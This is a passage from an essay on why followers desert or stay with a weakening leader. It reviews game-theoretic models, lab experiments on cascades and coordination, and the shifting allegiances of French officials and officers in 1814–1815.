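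Their analysis also gives a reason for caution about historical cases. Abbring and Yu discuss an earlier study, by the economist Áureo de Paula, of soldiers who deserted from the Union Army in the American Civil War. Men of the same company might desert together because each departure weakened and demoralised those who remained, which would be a cascade. But they might also do so because the same artillery fire had hit them all, or because men of similar courage had ended up in the same company. Similarly, a rush of departures after a defeat could be many people reacting separately to the defeat, in which case preventing the first departure would do little to prevent the others.

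### Ties formed on the way up

Supporters of a rising movement also get to know one another. In *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer study how these ties affect an uprising, inspired by Tunisia's in 2010–11. They simulate 100,000 discontented people, each with about ten acquaintances, and 20,000 "oppressors" who catch and jail active rebels. The main quantity, σ, is the average number of people one rebel rouses per step of the simulation. It is low when people are afraid to speak to each other. Two rebels who share a rebel acquaintance can form a new tie, and each new tie breaks with probability m at every step.

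The researchers raised σ slowly from 0 to 2 and then lowered it again. Rebellion took off when σ reached about 1. As σ fell, they recorded the value at which 99 per cent of people had gone quiet, and subtracted it from the take-off value to get the gap between the two. When new ties never broke, or broke with a probability of only 0.1 per step, the gap was large, and a substantial rebellion continued even when σ was very small. There was no gap when that probability was 0.5, or when rebels could form no new ties.

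Harsher policing only partly offset these ties. Longer jail terms reduced the number of active rebels but did not quite eliminate them, and better detection had only a mild effect. Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues use this to explain why governments after the Arab uprisings became more repressive than the ones before. That is a weak test, since a model with many adjustable parts can be expected to reproduce one broad fact, and this fact has several other possible explanations. Everyone in the simulation also already dislikes the government, so people stop rebelling out of fear, never because they have changed their minds about who will win. The result therefore applies more naturally to committed supporters than to opportunists. Still, it suggests that time matters, which the governors' example leaves out. Supporters who have worked together for a year may have ties that outlast a week of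 setbacks for their leader, while those who joined a few days before have had little chance to form any.

### Apparent strength

The models so far imply that a leader is safest when he is strongest, but *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, factions within a state choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating factions put their resources into a common pool, which is divided according to power. A faction that defects loses some resources but gains power for later rounds. As long as everyone cooperates, the powerful receive more and so grow more powerful, while the weaker factions' shares fall towards the level at which they would gain by rebelling.

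Eventually one faction defects. Each defection harms the remaining cooperators more than the one before. If enough factions are close to leaving, one departure can bring down the state. The state is therefore least stable when its leaders are most powerful and can afford foreign wars and grand buildings. The collapse eventually ends because defection spreads power more evenly until factions benefit from cooperating again.

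In Lawson and Oak's model, the weak factions that stayed loyal lose more power than anyone else when a cascade fails, which makes the next cascade more likely to succeed. A leader who has come through one wave of defections may therefore be in more danger from the next. In the previous section's model of learning, by contrast, a strong general who came through a series of defeats convinced more and more people that he was strong. Which model is the better guide probably depends on who bore the losses in the crisis. Supporters who stayed loyal have learned that the leader can survive, but if he made them bear the losses instead of protecting them, they have also learned that loyalty can leave them worse off.

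*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) supports the model by changing its assumptions and checking that collapses still occur. In one version, both the cost and the benefit of defecting shrink with distance from the capital, and the collapse could run from the edges inwards or from the centre outwards. The historical examples range from the revolts at the start of Xerxes's reign in Persia to the break-up of Alexander the Great's empire. The paper acknowledges that these examples are selective, and it doesn't count the powerful states that stayed whole. The model makes it plausible that a collapse can come at the peak of a leader's power, but it is poor evidence that collapses usually happen then.

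### How a leader can delay a reversal

A leader whose support is slipping can try to change what his supporters believe about him and about each other. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) works out the best way to do this when people gain by acting alike and get chances to switch at different times. The leader should keep quiet while support holds, and release news only if support falls too far short of a target.

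The news has to be very likely to make people slightly more confident, with a small chance of making them much less confident. It can't be good every time, because people who understood the policy would then ignore it. Suppose supporters think their leader is 50 per cent likely to be strong. He could release a report that has a 90 per cent chance of raising this to 53 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it to 23 per cent. On average their belief doesn't change, so they have no reason to distrust the policy.

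If confidence is already close to the level at which staying is best whatever others do, a supporter who is thinking of leaving can see that a few departures would trigger a report, that the report would probably push confidence over that level, and that those who choose after him would then stay. So he does better to stay too. If confidence is lower, it might take two favourable reports to reach that level, but the same reasoning applies to the second report and then to the first. The argument extends step by step to every level of confidence at which staying is worthwhile if everyone else stays. In a very large population, nobody leaves and the leader never has to release anything. Koh and colleagues compare this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a run on a bank without paying out.

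An unfavourable report must leave enough doubt about whether the leader is weak for him to try again. If it proved that he was weak, he wouldn't dare to release it when the time came, and supporters would know that.

The method would fail if all the supporters could leave at the same instant, because the report would come too late to prevent a mass exit. It also fails once staying is worse even for someone who is sure that everyone else will stay. In the worked example with free switching, that happens at strengths below 0.2. A leader that weak has to release precise news at once, despite a real chance that it will bring him down, because waiting only lowers his odds. Between 0.2 and 0.5, where whether the governors stay depends on what they expect of each other, the method might work very well. Koh and colleagues note that it can also help a leader who only wants to delay a certain fall.

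The model assumes that supporters can follow a long chain of reasoning and that they believe the leader's reports. A general has little control over the news when supporters have just seen the army flee. The model is more persuasive for setbacks that happen far away or that only experts can interpret.

### Reversible and sticky followings

Supporters can also stay and do less, an option that none of these models includes. Suppose that after a defeat the governors keep their oaths but send half the troops they promised, so that together they add 0.15 to the general's chances instead of 0.3. With both the switching cost and the penalty for leaving, the exit point rises from zero to 0.15. A general with a strength of 0.1, who would have kept everybody, now loses them all. This hedging is hard to punish because it is hard to see, and it can remove much of the protection that exit costs give him.

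The conditions under which supporters stay are fairly demanding. Supporters have to supply a good part of their side's strength and keep supplying it after the setback. Leaving has to make them worse off whichever side wins, whether because the leader can punish them at once or because the other side won't take them back. An offer of amnesty would weaken the second reason. It also helps the leader if supporters can't coordinate their departure.

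A modest setback may be enough to turn supporters back if they contribute little and can return with little penalty. If the governors added only 5 points to the general's chances and the penalty for switching were 0.02, they would join him at a strength of 0.51 and leave at 0.44. A general who had only just won them over would lose them all if his strength fell by slightly more than 0.07. If they differed widely in how much they liked him, he would lose them gradually instead.

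Supporters of a faltering winner can return to the side they left only if some people stayed there. In the opinion model in *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a committed minority that grows past a critical size converts everyone else to its view. If the minority later shrinks, the converts don't change back, because nobody who holds the old view is left to persuade them.

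## What laboratory experiments show

The models suggest that people who follow a leader because they treat each other's choices as evidence may think again after a little bad news, while those who follow because they would lose too much by leaving may stay long after they have stopped believing in the leader. Economists have recreated both situations in the laboratory, where they can control what each person knows and what each choice pays.

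### Guessing the urn

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues tested the belief model on about 380 students at two Californian universities, in groups of 20 or 40. In some sessions, one urn held five blue balls and four red ones, and the other held four blue and five red. In the rest, the split was six to three. A die roll selected an urn, and each student privately saw the colour of one of its balls. The students then guessed in turn which urn it was, seeing all the earlier guesses but nobody else's ball. A right guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

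In the standard model, a cascade starts once one urn is about two guesses ahead, and it never ends. Only 25 of the 322 sequences contained an unbroken cascade. In the others, students kept breaking the run, and in 84 per cent of these breaks the student had seen a ball that pointed to the other urn. The average number of cascades in a sequence ranged from about 3 to 7.5, depending on the length of the sequence and the mix of balls.

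But when a cascade broke, the next one usually formed on the same urn. After a cascade on the wrong urn broke, the next was on the right urn just over 21 per cent of the time, and after a cascade on the right urn broke, the next was on the wrong urn less than 6 per cent of the time. Reversals were therefore uncommon, though 63 per cent of them were from the wrong urn to the right one.

Reversals were also less common than would be expected from the arithmetic for the rebel general. If everyone after a break had followed their own ball until one urn was two ahead again, wrong cascades would have reversed 53 per cent of the time with the six-to-three urns and 34 per cent with the five-to-four urns. The actual rates were 20 to 31 per cent with the six-to-three urns and 11 to 23 per cent with the five-to-four urns. One reason is that many students ignored the dissenter. Among those who guessed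 immediately after a break and whose own ball supported the dissenter, more than four in ten still sided with the old majority.

Goeree and colleagues explain the frequent breaks with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would lose them more, and everyone allows for this. They also found that students trusted their own ball too much, treating it as about two and a half balls. This error helps the group because people still act partly on their own evidence during a run, so each guess adds a little information, and later cascades were right more often than earlier ones.

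Cascades broke less often when the private evidence was better. With the five-to-four urns, 5 of 172 sequences had an unbroken cascade, and with the six-to-three urns, 20 of 150 had one. In one extra session, where each ball indicated the correct urn three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had one. Constant breaking and re-forming may therefore be typical only when everyone is close to guessing.

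### Better-informed people and public news

A general's staff officers know more than his soldiers, so they might be expected to break a mistaken cascade. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, tested this with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each session, nine students guessed publicly in turn, each after seeing a ball that indicated the right answer two times in three. Seven others saw the same public guesses, but their balls indicated the right answer four times in five, and their own guesses were kept secret. A right guess earned 10 francs (about $1.33 at the time) and a wrong one cost 5 francs (about $0.67).

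In the standard model, the better-informed students should always follow their own ball, because a run of guesses never provides more evidence than about two of the weaker balls. In 107 situations, one of these students should have broken a cascade, but they did so only about a third of the time. When five or more people in a row had made the same guess, they did so 15 per cent of the time.

In half of the sessions, the students were also paid to estimate accurately how likely each urn was. Their confidence in the majority's urn kept rising with each extra guess, roughly as if every guess had revealed a new ball. If that were so, three matching guesses would make the odds 8 to 1, and a contrary ball that is right four times in five would cut them to 2 to 1, still in favour of the majority. The governor who treats twenty joiners as twenty favourable reports makes a similar mistake.

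It wasn't a foolish mistake in this setting, because the less-informed students often followed their own balls during a run, so long runs contained more evidence than the standard model allows. The better-informed students were right 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 76 per cent they would have achieved by following the model. When their own ball was right, however, they did worse than the model's players, because some of them gave up a correct view to join a mistaken majority.

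So a cascade's length matters much more than it does in the standard model. Short cascades break too easily because people trust their own evidence more than they should, while long ones are too hard to break because people think a long run contains more evidence than it does. The long sequences in California fit this pattern. With the six-to-three urns, fewer than 10 per cent of cascades collapsed after a dozen identical guesses, according to Ziegelmeyer and colleagues. If real followings behave the same way, a setback in the first days should do far more damage than an equally bad one after many people have joined.

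These studies tested private evidence, but a lost battle is public. The closest laboratory equivalent comes from an experiment that the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997. After the fourth guess in each group of six, everyone saw one or two extra balls from the urn. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues went back over the results and found 13 situations in which a participant had several balls contradicting an established cascade, which collapsed in five of them. Thirteen cases are too few to settle much, but they don't support the idea that a little public news usually destroys a cascade.

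Being watched may also affect how readily people dissent. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, ran two lines of students side by side and published the guesses of only one line. When the financial case for following the majority was moderately weak, students whose guesses would be published were less likely than the others to follow it against their own evidence. March and Ziegelmeyer think these students were trying to help those who came after them. Open dissent in a laboratory carries little risk, but visibility makes dissent dangerous in an army or a ministry, so it could easily discourage dissent there.

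### When popularity corrects itself

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt (2019) argues that a bad choice can stay popular only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 95 per cent of people have chosen the worse of two options, but only 55 per cent of newcomers do. The worse option's share then shrinks, so the next newcomers see a smaller lead and even fewer of them choose it. Social influence can therefore mislead many individuals and still be too weak to keep a mistake popular.

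He applied this test to six earlier studies, including Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing actors give the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time. When just one earlier person had given the right answer, the figure fell to 9 per cent. In all six studies, people did not choose the popular option often enough for its lead to last.

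Van de Rijt then ran an online experiment long enough for the process to finish. The 5,068 participants chose between pairs of things such as wallpapers, songs and invented election candidates. Of those who weren't shown other people's choices, 31 to 41 per cent picked the less popular item in each pair. Most participants saw false counts that gave the less popular item a 93 per cent lead. The first hundred of them split about evenly on average, and the lead then gradually disappeared. In all seven pairs, the item people preferred when choosing independently ended up ahead.

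The false counts totaled fewer than 150 votes per pair, while about 3,500 people saw the counts when making each choice. A false lead of many thousands would have taken longer to disappear. Many of the questions were also matters of taste, where "better" only means what most people choose without influence from others.

The result changed when people couldn't freely choose the alternative. In another version of the experiment, participants came across each option in proportion to its popularity, and many never got the chance to pick the better one. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt expects bad choices to last where structural forces like this limit people's choices. His other examples include bank runs, technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, and groups that punish dissent.

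### The same game after a different history

In a second group of experiments, people have little or nothing to learn about which outcome is best. Their difficulty is that what each person earns depends on what the others do. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, put 128 students at Purdue University into 32 groups of four, which stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, every member chose high or low effort, worth 6 and 1.5 respectively. A player's earnings in dollars were

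the lowest effort in the group − c × the player's own effort,

where c is the cost of effort. When c is 0.5, everyone earns $3 if all four choose high effort, and $0.75 if all four choose low. A player who chooses high while somebody else chooses low loses $1.50. High effort is therefore best for the group but risky for each member.

Half the groups started with a cost just below zero, which rose slowly to just above 1 and then fell again. The other half started with a high cost, which fell and then rose. Each group therefore passed through c = 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time.

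| Path to a cost of 0.5 | Rounds in which the whole group chose high effort |
|---|---|
| Cost has risen from its low starting point | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Cost has fallen from its high starting point | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Cost started low, rose to its peak and has fallen back | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Cost started high, fell to its lowest and has risen again | 33 of 48 (69%) |

The first two rows clearly show hysteresis. Groups that had cooperated when the cost was low mostly kept cooperating as it rose, while groups that faced the same payoffs after a bad start rarely cooperated. When the cost had risen to 0.99, 42 of 64 students still chose high effort, although they could gain at most about four cents over the safe choice and would lose $4.44 if anyone in their group chose low.

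The third row is the most relevant to setbacks because its groups had been through a period in which high effort was a losing choice whatever the others did. If only the latest change in conditions mattered, they should have cooperated about as rarely as the groups in the second row, but they cooperated more than four times as often. Their earlier success seems to have made it easier for them to trust each other again. A following that breaks up in a crisis may therefore be easier to rebuild than the simple model of hysteresis implies.

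A temporary improvement also had lasting effects. The groups that started with a high cost rose from 13 to 69 per cent after a period of low costs. Romero also cites an experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that began small and grew gradually to 12 members could keep up high effort, while groups that began with 12 never could. A side that builds its following slowly may hold it better than one that gains the same number at once.

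### The conformity trap

*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017) examines groups with a bad habit, whereas Romero's groups mostly kept a good one. The experiment had 900 students in San Diego, mostly in groups of 20. In each of 31 rounds, the players were paired at random and each chose blue or green. A player earned 30 points for choosing the colour they preferred and 20 for the other. If the two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every other group member who had chosen the opposite colour.

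At first everybody preferred blue. Everyone knew that in every later round, each player who still preferred blue had a 10 per cent chance of changing permanently to green. A majority could be expected to prefer green by round 8, and about 96 per cent by the last round. None of the six groups that played this basic version switched to green. At most three people chose green in the same round before giving up.

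The payoffs explain why. If k of the other 19 players choose green, a player who prefers green can expect to earn

30 − 4(19 − k)²/19 by choosing green, and

20 − 4k²/19 by choosing blue.

The difference simplifies to 8k − 66, so choosing green earns more than choosing blue only when at least nine others also choose green. The first person to switch earns 66 points less than they would by staying on blue, or nearly $2 less in a single round.

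Andreoni and colleagues tried seven changes to the game, with six groups for each.

| Change | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Players who prefer green earn 50 for choosing it | 6 of 6 |
| Penalty of 1 point per person instead of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Anonymous poll in round 14 | 5 of 6 |
| Top earnings for the first four to adopt the final majority colour | 3 of 6 |
| Groups of ten, with the same penalty for going first | 3 of 6 |
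| Faster feedback on how many chose each colour | 1 of 6 |
| Players set the penalties themselves | 1 of 6 |

The higher reward and the lower penalty worked largely by reducing the number of companions a first mover needed. By the same arithmetic, that number falls from nine to six with the higher reward and to five with the lower penalty. In a later version of the study, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) found that a threshold model accurately predicted what happened in 96 per cent of their groups. Even with the higher reward, groups reached the tipping point between rounds 7 and 20, though switching by round 4 would have been best for them.

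The poll gave people a moment at which to move together and some evidence that others would, without changing the payoffs. Only 67 per cent of those who preferred green voted for it, although the vote was anonymous and cost nothing. Some probably feared that a narrow majority would lead to several rounds of expensive disagreement, as happened after some of the evenly split polls. In the one group that stayed on blue, more than three quarters of the players preferred green, but green received only 35 per cent of the votes.

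Rewards for first movers produced more first movers but often too few followers. The least cautious people responded to the reward, and they were the most likely to go first anyway. Groups that tried and failed did worse than groups that never tried, earning an average of 15.7 points a round compared with 19.9 in the basic game. Only three of six groups switched, so the reward may also have made little difference.

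Faster feedback made people less willing to try green. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that an immediate reminder that everyone else was still conforming discouraged them. Better information alone may therefore fail to free people from a side they no longer want to support, because learning that most others still obey may keep them in line.

Among the players who set their own penalties, those who preferred green but were still choosing blue set an average penalty of 3.1 points per person against people who chose green. Those who preferred blue set 2.7, a difference that could be due to chance. People who wanted change punished it about as heavily as its opponents did because, while change looked unlikely, they wanted to discourage mismatches that would cost them money. Supporters who have privately lost faith in a leader might similarly help him punish deserters.

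### Why the results differ

The experiments suggest that young cascades of belief break more easily than the standard model implies, but long ones break less easily. Conventions that people enforce with penalties, by contrast, can survive even when almost everyone knows they have become harmful.

The cost of dissenting alone is probably the main reason. A student who broke a new cascade because of a contrary ball gave up about 30 cents in expected earnings with the six-to-three urns and about 10 cents with the five-to-four urns, whether or not anyone followed. A student who chose green alone gave up nearly $2 and would keep losing money until many others joined.

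Dissent also affects the next person differently in the two kinds of experiment. In the urn experiments, one contrary guess is evidence that the next student can use without giving anything up. In the colour game, dissent is hardly evidence of anything, since everyone already knows that most people want to change. It only reduces the next person's loss from moving by 8 points, which isn't much help when the starting loss is 66.

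Each student in the urn experiments also adds new evidence by drawing a ball, so the group has many chances to correct a mistaken belief. Real supporters may all get their news from the same few sources, in which case a mistaken belief could last much longer.

Students in the urn experiments, like the governors in the learning model, chose once and couldn't take it back. In the effort and colour games, the same people chose again in every round, so they are better models of supporters deciding whether to abandon a side. People were also slower to change in these games.

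A group does not always get stuck when its members benefit from matching each other. Andreoni and colleagues cite experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which people chose between two competing technologies, each more valuable when others used it too. The groups reliably moved to the better one, even when the experimenters had first forced them to use the worse one. Whether a group gets stuck seems to depend a great deal on how much the first person to switch loses.

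A supporter of a faltering general faces both problems, since he is unsure who will win and may suffer if he leaves alone. A defeat could change his mind about the general within a day, but he might still stay until he expects enough others to leave. A public defeat might work like the poll by giving everyone the same moment to act, but unlike the poll, it doesn't reveal what other people want.

### What the laboratory leaves out

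In the urn, effort and colour games, students played with strangers for small sums. Fear of prison or death would presumably deter dissent much more than losing $2 does. But the students couldn't talk to each other, whereas officers who have served together for years can arrange in private to leave at the same time. The experiments can't show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

None of the experiments had a leader. The penalties came from fixed rules or from the other players, and they were just as large after a failed attempt at change as before it. A real leader can single out the first deserter for punishment, or pay those who are wavering to stay, at least until he becomes too weak to do either.

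The urn experiments also had no contender who could fight back. Nobody tried to make one urn look like the other, and neither colour could recover from a bad round by winning the next one. Participants also didn't make a side stronger by following it.

Finally, participants had to choose one option or the other whenever their turn came. They could not put off the decision, choose blue in public while promising support to green, or join one side and do as little as possible for it. The experiments therefore can't show how much people would hedge after a setback.

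## France, 1814–1815: officials and officers who changed sides more than once

Between April 1814 and July 1815, France changed rulers three times, and each time the same officials and officers had to decide whom to serve. Many of them waited or dealt with both sides at once, which the students in the laboratory could not do.

The Revolution of 1789 led to the abolition of the French monarchy and the execution of King Louis XVI, of the house of Bourbon, in 1793. Napoleon Bonaparte, a general, seized power in 1799 and became emperor in 1804. Most senior officials and officers owed their careers to him, and many families owned land that revolutionary governments had taken from the Church and from émigrés, opponents who had fled abroad. In 1812 Napoleon lost most of a huge army in Russia. A coalition that included Russia, Austria, Prussia and Britain beat him at Leipzig in October 1813 and invaded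 France that winter. Louis XVI's brother, who called himself Louis XVIII, was waiting in England for a chance to return.

### Spring 1814: a cheap exit

Napoleon's support inside France survived the Russian disaster of 1812. His secretary Fleury de Chaboulon, in *Memoirs of the Private Life, Return, and Reign of Napoleon in 1815*, recalls new armies forming "as if by enchantment" the following year. Foreign rulers with their own states to save left him first. Several German princes changed sides around the time of Leipzig, and Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law and king of Naples, did so in January 1814. French officials mostly kept working for Napoleon until the enemy was in Paris.

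Napoleon's rule ended within a week of the allies entering Paris on 31 March 1814. On 2 April the Senate, whose members owed their positions to him, voted to depose him. He still had an army at Fontainebleau, south of the city, but on 4 April Marshal Michel Ney and several other marshals told him that it would not march on Paris. He offered to abdicate in favour of his young son. That night the corps of Marshal Marmont, who had been negotiating secretly with the Austrians, marched into the allied lines. Most of the soldiers had not known where they were going, and they mutinied when they found out. Napoleon's offer had carried weight only because the army seemed united behind him. Tsar Alexander of Russia now rejected it, and on 6 April Napoleon abdicated unconditionally.

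Fleury was a devoted partisan of Napoleon, so his account of how completely the country gave up on Napoleon deserves some weight. He writes that people were exhausted and had come to believe that only Napoleon's death would bring peace. The Bourbons also made it easy to leave him by promising that soldiers would keep their ranks, public servants would keep their posts, and nobody would suffer for past politics. At first they kept this promise for most civilians. *Re-writing the French Revolutionary Tradition* (Alexander, 2003) reports that only about a quarter of the imperial administrative corps lost their posts.

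### March 1815: from the coast to Paris

The army fared worse. According to Alexander, by early 1815 the government had cut it by about three-fifths, put 12,000 officers on half-pay and given good positions to émigrés who had fought against France. Rumours were also spreading through the countryside that feudal dues would return. Even so, the king was the expected winner when Napoleon escaped from Elba, the Mediterranean island where the allies had sent him, and landed near Antibes on 1 March with roughly 1,200 men.

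People on the coast thought Napoleon had little chance. According to the history website Age of Revolution, the residents of Cannes showed little interest, and the garrison at Antibes captured 25 of his men when they tried to win it over. The year before, a mob in the same region had nearly torn him apart on his way into exile. He therefore took a mountain road towards Grenoble, avoiding the people most likely to resist him and travelling almost as fast as the news.

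On 7 March 1815, at Laffrey near Grenoble, a battalion of the king's infantry blocked the road. No unit had yet gone over to Napoleon. He walked forward alone into easy range, and their captain ordered them to fire, but nobody obeyed. Napoleon opened his coat and invited them to shoot their emperor, and they ran to him, cheering. Many swapped the king's white cockade, a ribbon badge worn on the hat, for the tricolour cockade of the Revolution and the Empire, which they had kept.

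Expected victory may explain a little of this, since the battalion was slightly outnumbered on the spot, but it can't explain much, because the king still had the rest of the army. The moment after the order to fire probably mattered more. A soldier who privately wanted Napoleon back could not have been sure how many of his comrades did too, and then he heard that none of them had fired. The order worked like the anonymous poll in the colour game, except that it also showed each man that he would not be acting alone.

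Napoleon is supposed to have predicted that if the first battalion came over to him, the rest would follow. Such predictions are often embellished afterwards, but this one matches what happened. Colonel La Bédoyère brought over his regiment the same day, and Grenoble opened its gates that evening. At Lyon, three days later, the king's brother, Count of Artois, and Marshal Macdonald both tried to organise a defence. Their soldiers knew that the Grenoble garrison had gone over without a fight, and they would not even cheer for the king. Both commanders fled the city.

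Ney was serving the king and had promised to bring Napoleon back to Paris in an iron cage. By the night of 13 March he was at Lons-le-Saunier, in eastern France, with a few thousand men whom he no longer trusted to fight. He knew that Grenoble and Lyon had fallen. He later testified that messengers from Napoleon had also assured him that Austria had approved the return. The next morning he read his troops a proclamation declaring the Bourbon cause lost for ever, and they went over to Napoleon with him.

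The messengers' assurance was false. On 13 March the powers meeting in Vienna had declared Napoleon an outlaw, though the news could not have reached Ney overnight. The earlier defections were good evidence that the French army would not fight Napoleon, but no evidence that Napoleon could survive a war with the rest of Europe. That mattered more for an officer thinking beyond the next month, but Ney may not have been thinking that far ahead.

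After Ney changed sides, Paris was almost undefended. Louis fled shortly after midnight on 20 March, and Napoleon arrived that evening. *The Hundred Days*, an episode of the history podcast The Siècle, draws on the historian Philip Mansel to describe former ministers, councillors and valets arriving at the palace before Napoleon did, wearing the imperial uniforms they had kept. The king's guard shrank from 6,000 men on 1 March to 450 by 26 March. Some had lost their way in the mud, but many more had deserted. The writer Alfred de Vigny, who was with the guard, saw people in one town sewing tricolour flags before the king's soldiers had left.

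A pamphlet that circulated in Paris, quoted in Lentz's *Les Cent-Jours* (2018), mocked how quickly allegiances changed. It calls Napoleon "the Monster" when he leaves Elba, "the Usurper" at Grenoble, "Bonaparte" when Ney joins him, and "His Imperial Majesty" on the day he is due at the palace. According to Kurtz's *Napoleon in 1815*, Colonel Girod de l'Ain carried both a white cockade and a tricolour one on his way to Paris, and put on whichever matched the flag on the next village's church tower.

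### Waiting for the war

Napoleon's second reign, known as the Hundred Days, soon looked precarious. On 25 March the powers signed a treaty of alliance against him. The French foreign ministry's Archives diplomatiques notes that they were careful to say they were making war on the usurper and not on France. An official could therefore expect Napoleon to control France for some weeks and then face most of Europe. Few officials openly went back to the king at this stage, and many people instead did as little as they could.

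The plebiscite on Napoleon's new constitution in the spring of 1815 gives some idea of how many people avoided taking sides. MDWiki's *1815 French constitutional referendum* reports that 79 per cent of the 7.5 million eligible voters abstained. The announced result was 1,305,206 in favour and 4,206 against. Voters had to sign open registers, which could bring them trouble at once if they voted against the constitution, or later if they voted for it and the king returned, so it was safer to stay at home.

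Some abstainers had reasons other than waiting to see who would win. Many people were in the habit of not voting. Napoleon had received about two million more votes in the plebiscite of 1804 than in 1815, but even that total would have been less than half of the 1815 electorate. Some of his own supporters disliked the constitution. Abstention in his plebiscites also followed old loyalties. CHNM's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites*, based on the standard study of the 1815 vote, shows the least enthusiasm in the royalist west and the most in the east and centre. If fear of backing the loser had been the only reason to abstain, abstention should have been high everywhere.

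The parliamentary elections are better evidence that people waited to see who would win. In May 1815 the electoral colleges, bodies of local notables, failed to reach a quorum of half their members in 67 of the fewer than 90 departments, according to Napoleon-Empire's *The House of representatives*. The Siècle's *The Unexpected Chamber* reports that turnout was above 70 per cent in August, when the war was over and the king was back. The voters were much the same kind of people, but they now knew who had won. The comparison is imperfect because royalist gangs frightened opponents away from the polls in parts of the south.

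Joseph Fouché, Napoleon's minister of police, took hedging much further. He had voted for the execution of Louis XVI and had served nearly every government since. While working for Napoleon, he arranged for an agent to meet an envoy of Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, in Basel. Napoleon found out and sent Fleury. In *Les Cent Jours*, the French edition of his memoirs, Fleury describes how he hurried to reach the inn before Fouché's agent and posed as the man the envoy was expecting. Napoleon left Fouché in office. Lentz finds that Napoleon gave all his ministers more freedom than before, including Fouché, who was by then an enemy within the government. Lentz also finds that Napoleon could no longer see clearly what was happening in his own administration, where the appointment of new prefects had become a muddle. Napoleon probably had too few reliable people to punish every official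 who hedged.

### People who did not follow

In some regions people fought Napoleon when he looked like the winner. In the south, the king's nephew, the Duke of Angoulême, raised volunteers, but Napoleon's forces nearly surrounded them and they capitulated on 8 April. In the west, royalists rose in mid-April. Napoleon had to form an army of nearly 20,000 men to fight them, and those men would have been a considerable addition to the roughly 72,000 he had at Waterloo. The final peace in the west came on 26 June, four days after he abdicated.

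Several marshals also refused to rejoin Napoleon. Marmont and Victor followed the king to Belgium, while Macdonald, Oudinot and Gouvion Saint-Cyr stayed in France but would not serve. Macdonald had been one of the last to leave Napoleon in 1814, so he was not quick to change sides either time. He benefited from the king's return, becoming head of the Legion of Honour in July 1815, but he could not have counted on that in March.

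Napoleon had committed supporters too. Perhaps half a million people joined federations to defend his government, and Alexander notes that recruitment sped up until Waterloo. Opportunists would have become harder to recruit as the allied armies approached.

General Bourmont, a nobleman who had fought against the Revolution and later served Napoleon, is harder to classify. He was with Ney on 14 March, accepted command of a division under Napoleon, and deserted to the Prussians on 15 June, three days before Waterloo. According to *The French General who changed sides* (The Chairman, 2016), half of his divisional staff went with him, but his soldiers did not. The Prussian commander, Marshal Blücher, refused to see him.

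Bourmont could not have known when he left that Napoleon would lose, and Napoleon beat the Prussians at Ligny on 16 June. Bourmont may have been a royalist waiting for his chance, since he gave up his career in 1830 rather than serve the king who replaced the Bourbons, but it would then be odd that he took a command from Napoleon. His departure did not set off a wave of desertions. The troops despised him for it, and the army fought hard for the next three days.

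### June and July 1815: leaving Napoleon without joining the king

At Waterloo the French army broke when it saw the Imperial Guard, its best troops, fall back. Napoleon reached Paris on 21 June. His position was poor but not hopeless, since about 30,000 men under Marshal Grouchy had missed the battle and were retreating in good order. That day the Chamber of Representatives declared itself in permanent session and made any attempt to dissolve it treason. Archontology's *France* records that the Chamber then demanded that he abdicate and threatened to depose him if he refused. He abdicated on 22 June.

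Most of the deputies had never been devoted to Napoleon. Many were liberals and republicans who had preferred him to the Bourbons. Once he had lost, he was the main obstacle to peace. On the day of the abdication, Ney told the upper house that the army could not hold off the enemy and that the only option was to negotiate. He had commanded Napoleon's left wing at Waterloo, so his listeners had good reason to believe him, though he exaggerated the army's losses.

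But the deputies recognised Napoleon's son as emperor and set up a five-man Commission of Government with Fouché as its president. For two weeks France had a government that had left Napoleon's side without joining Louis's. Fouché persuaded his colleagues to give up Paris without a battle while he negotiated with the Duke of Wellington, the British commander, about restoring the king.

The army commanders disagreed with one another, and some took conflicting positions themselves. Marshal Davout, the minister of war, advised on 27 June that the king should return, but three days later he signed an address from his generals to the Chamber that rejected the Bourbons. He had probably concluded that the war was lost, but he still had to command an army that hated the likely winner. On 3 July the two sides signed a convention under which his troops left Paris and withdrew behind the Loire. They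 submitted to the king in mid-July.

Some fortress commanders who refused to surrender to foreigners opened their gates to Louis. The Siècle, again following Mansel, stresses that Louis had fled in March without giving up his claim to the throne, and that royalist refugees gathered around his court in Belgium during April. People tired of the war could therefore turn to him instead of the invaders. The Tsar favoured the king's cousin, the Duke of Orléans, but the Duke had less support among the other allies.

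Louis made Fouché his minister of police on the eve of his return to Paris on 8 July. Napoleon's former secretary Bourrienne watched Fouché swear the oath, and writes in *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte* that Fouché "always served the party he knew must triumph". Bourrienne had a grudge, because he could not return to his own job in the Paris police under a man he had recently been ordered to arrest. His description of the streets on 8 July is more trustworthy, because it doesn't help his case against Fouché. He saw people in white cockades walking with people in tricolour ones, and nobody seemed to mind.

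### Attachment, interest and expectation

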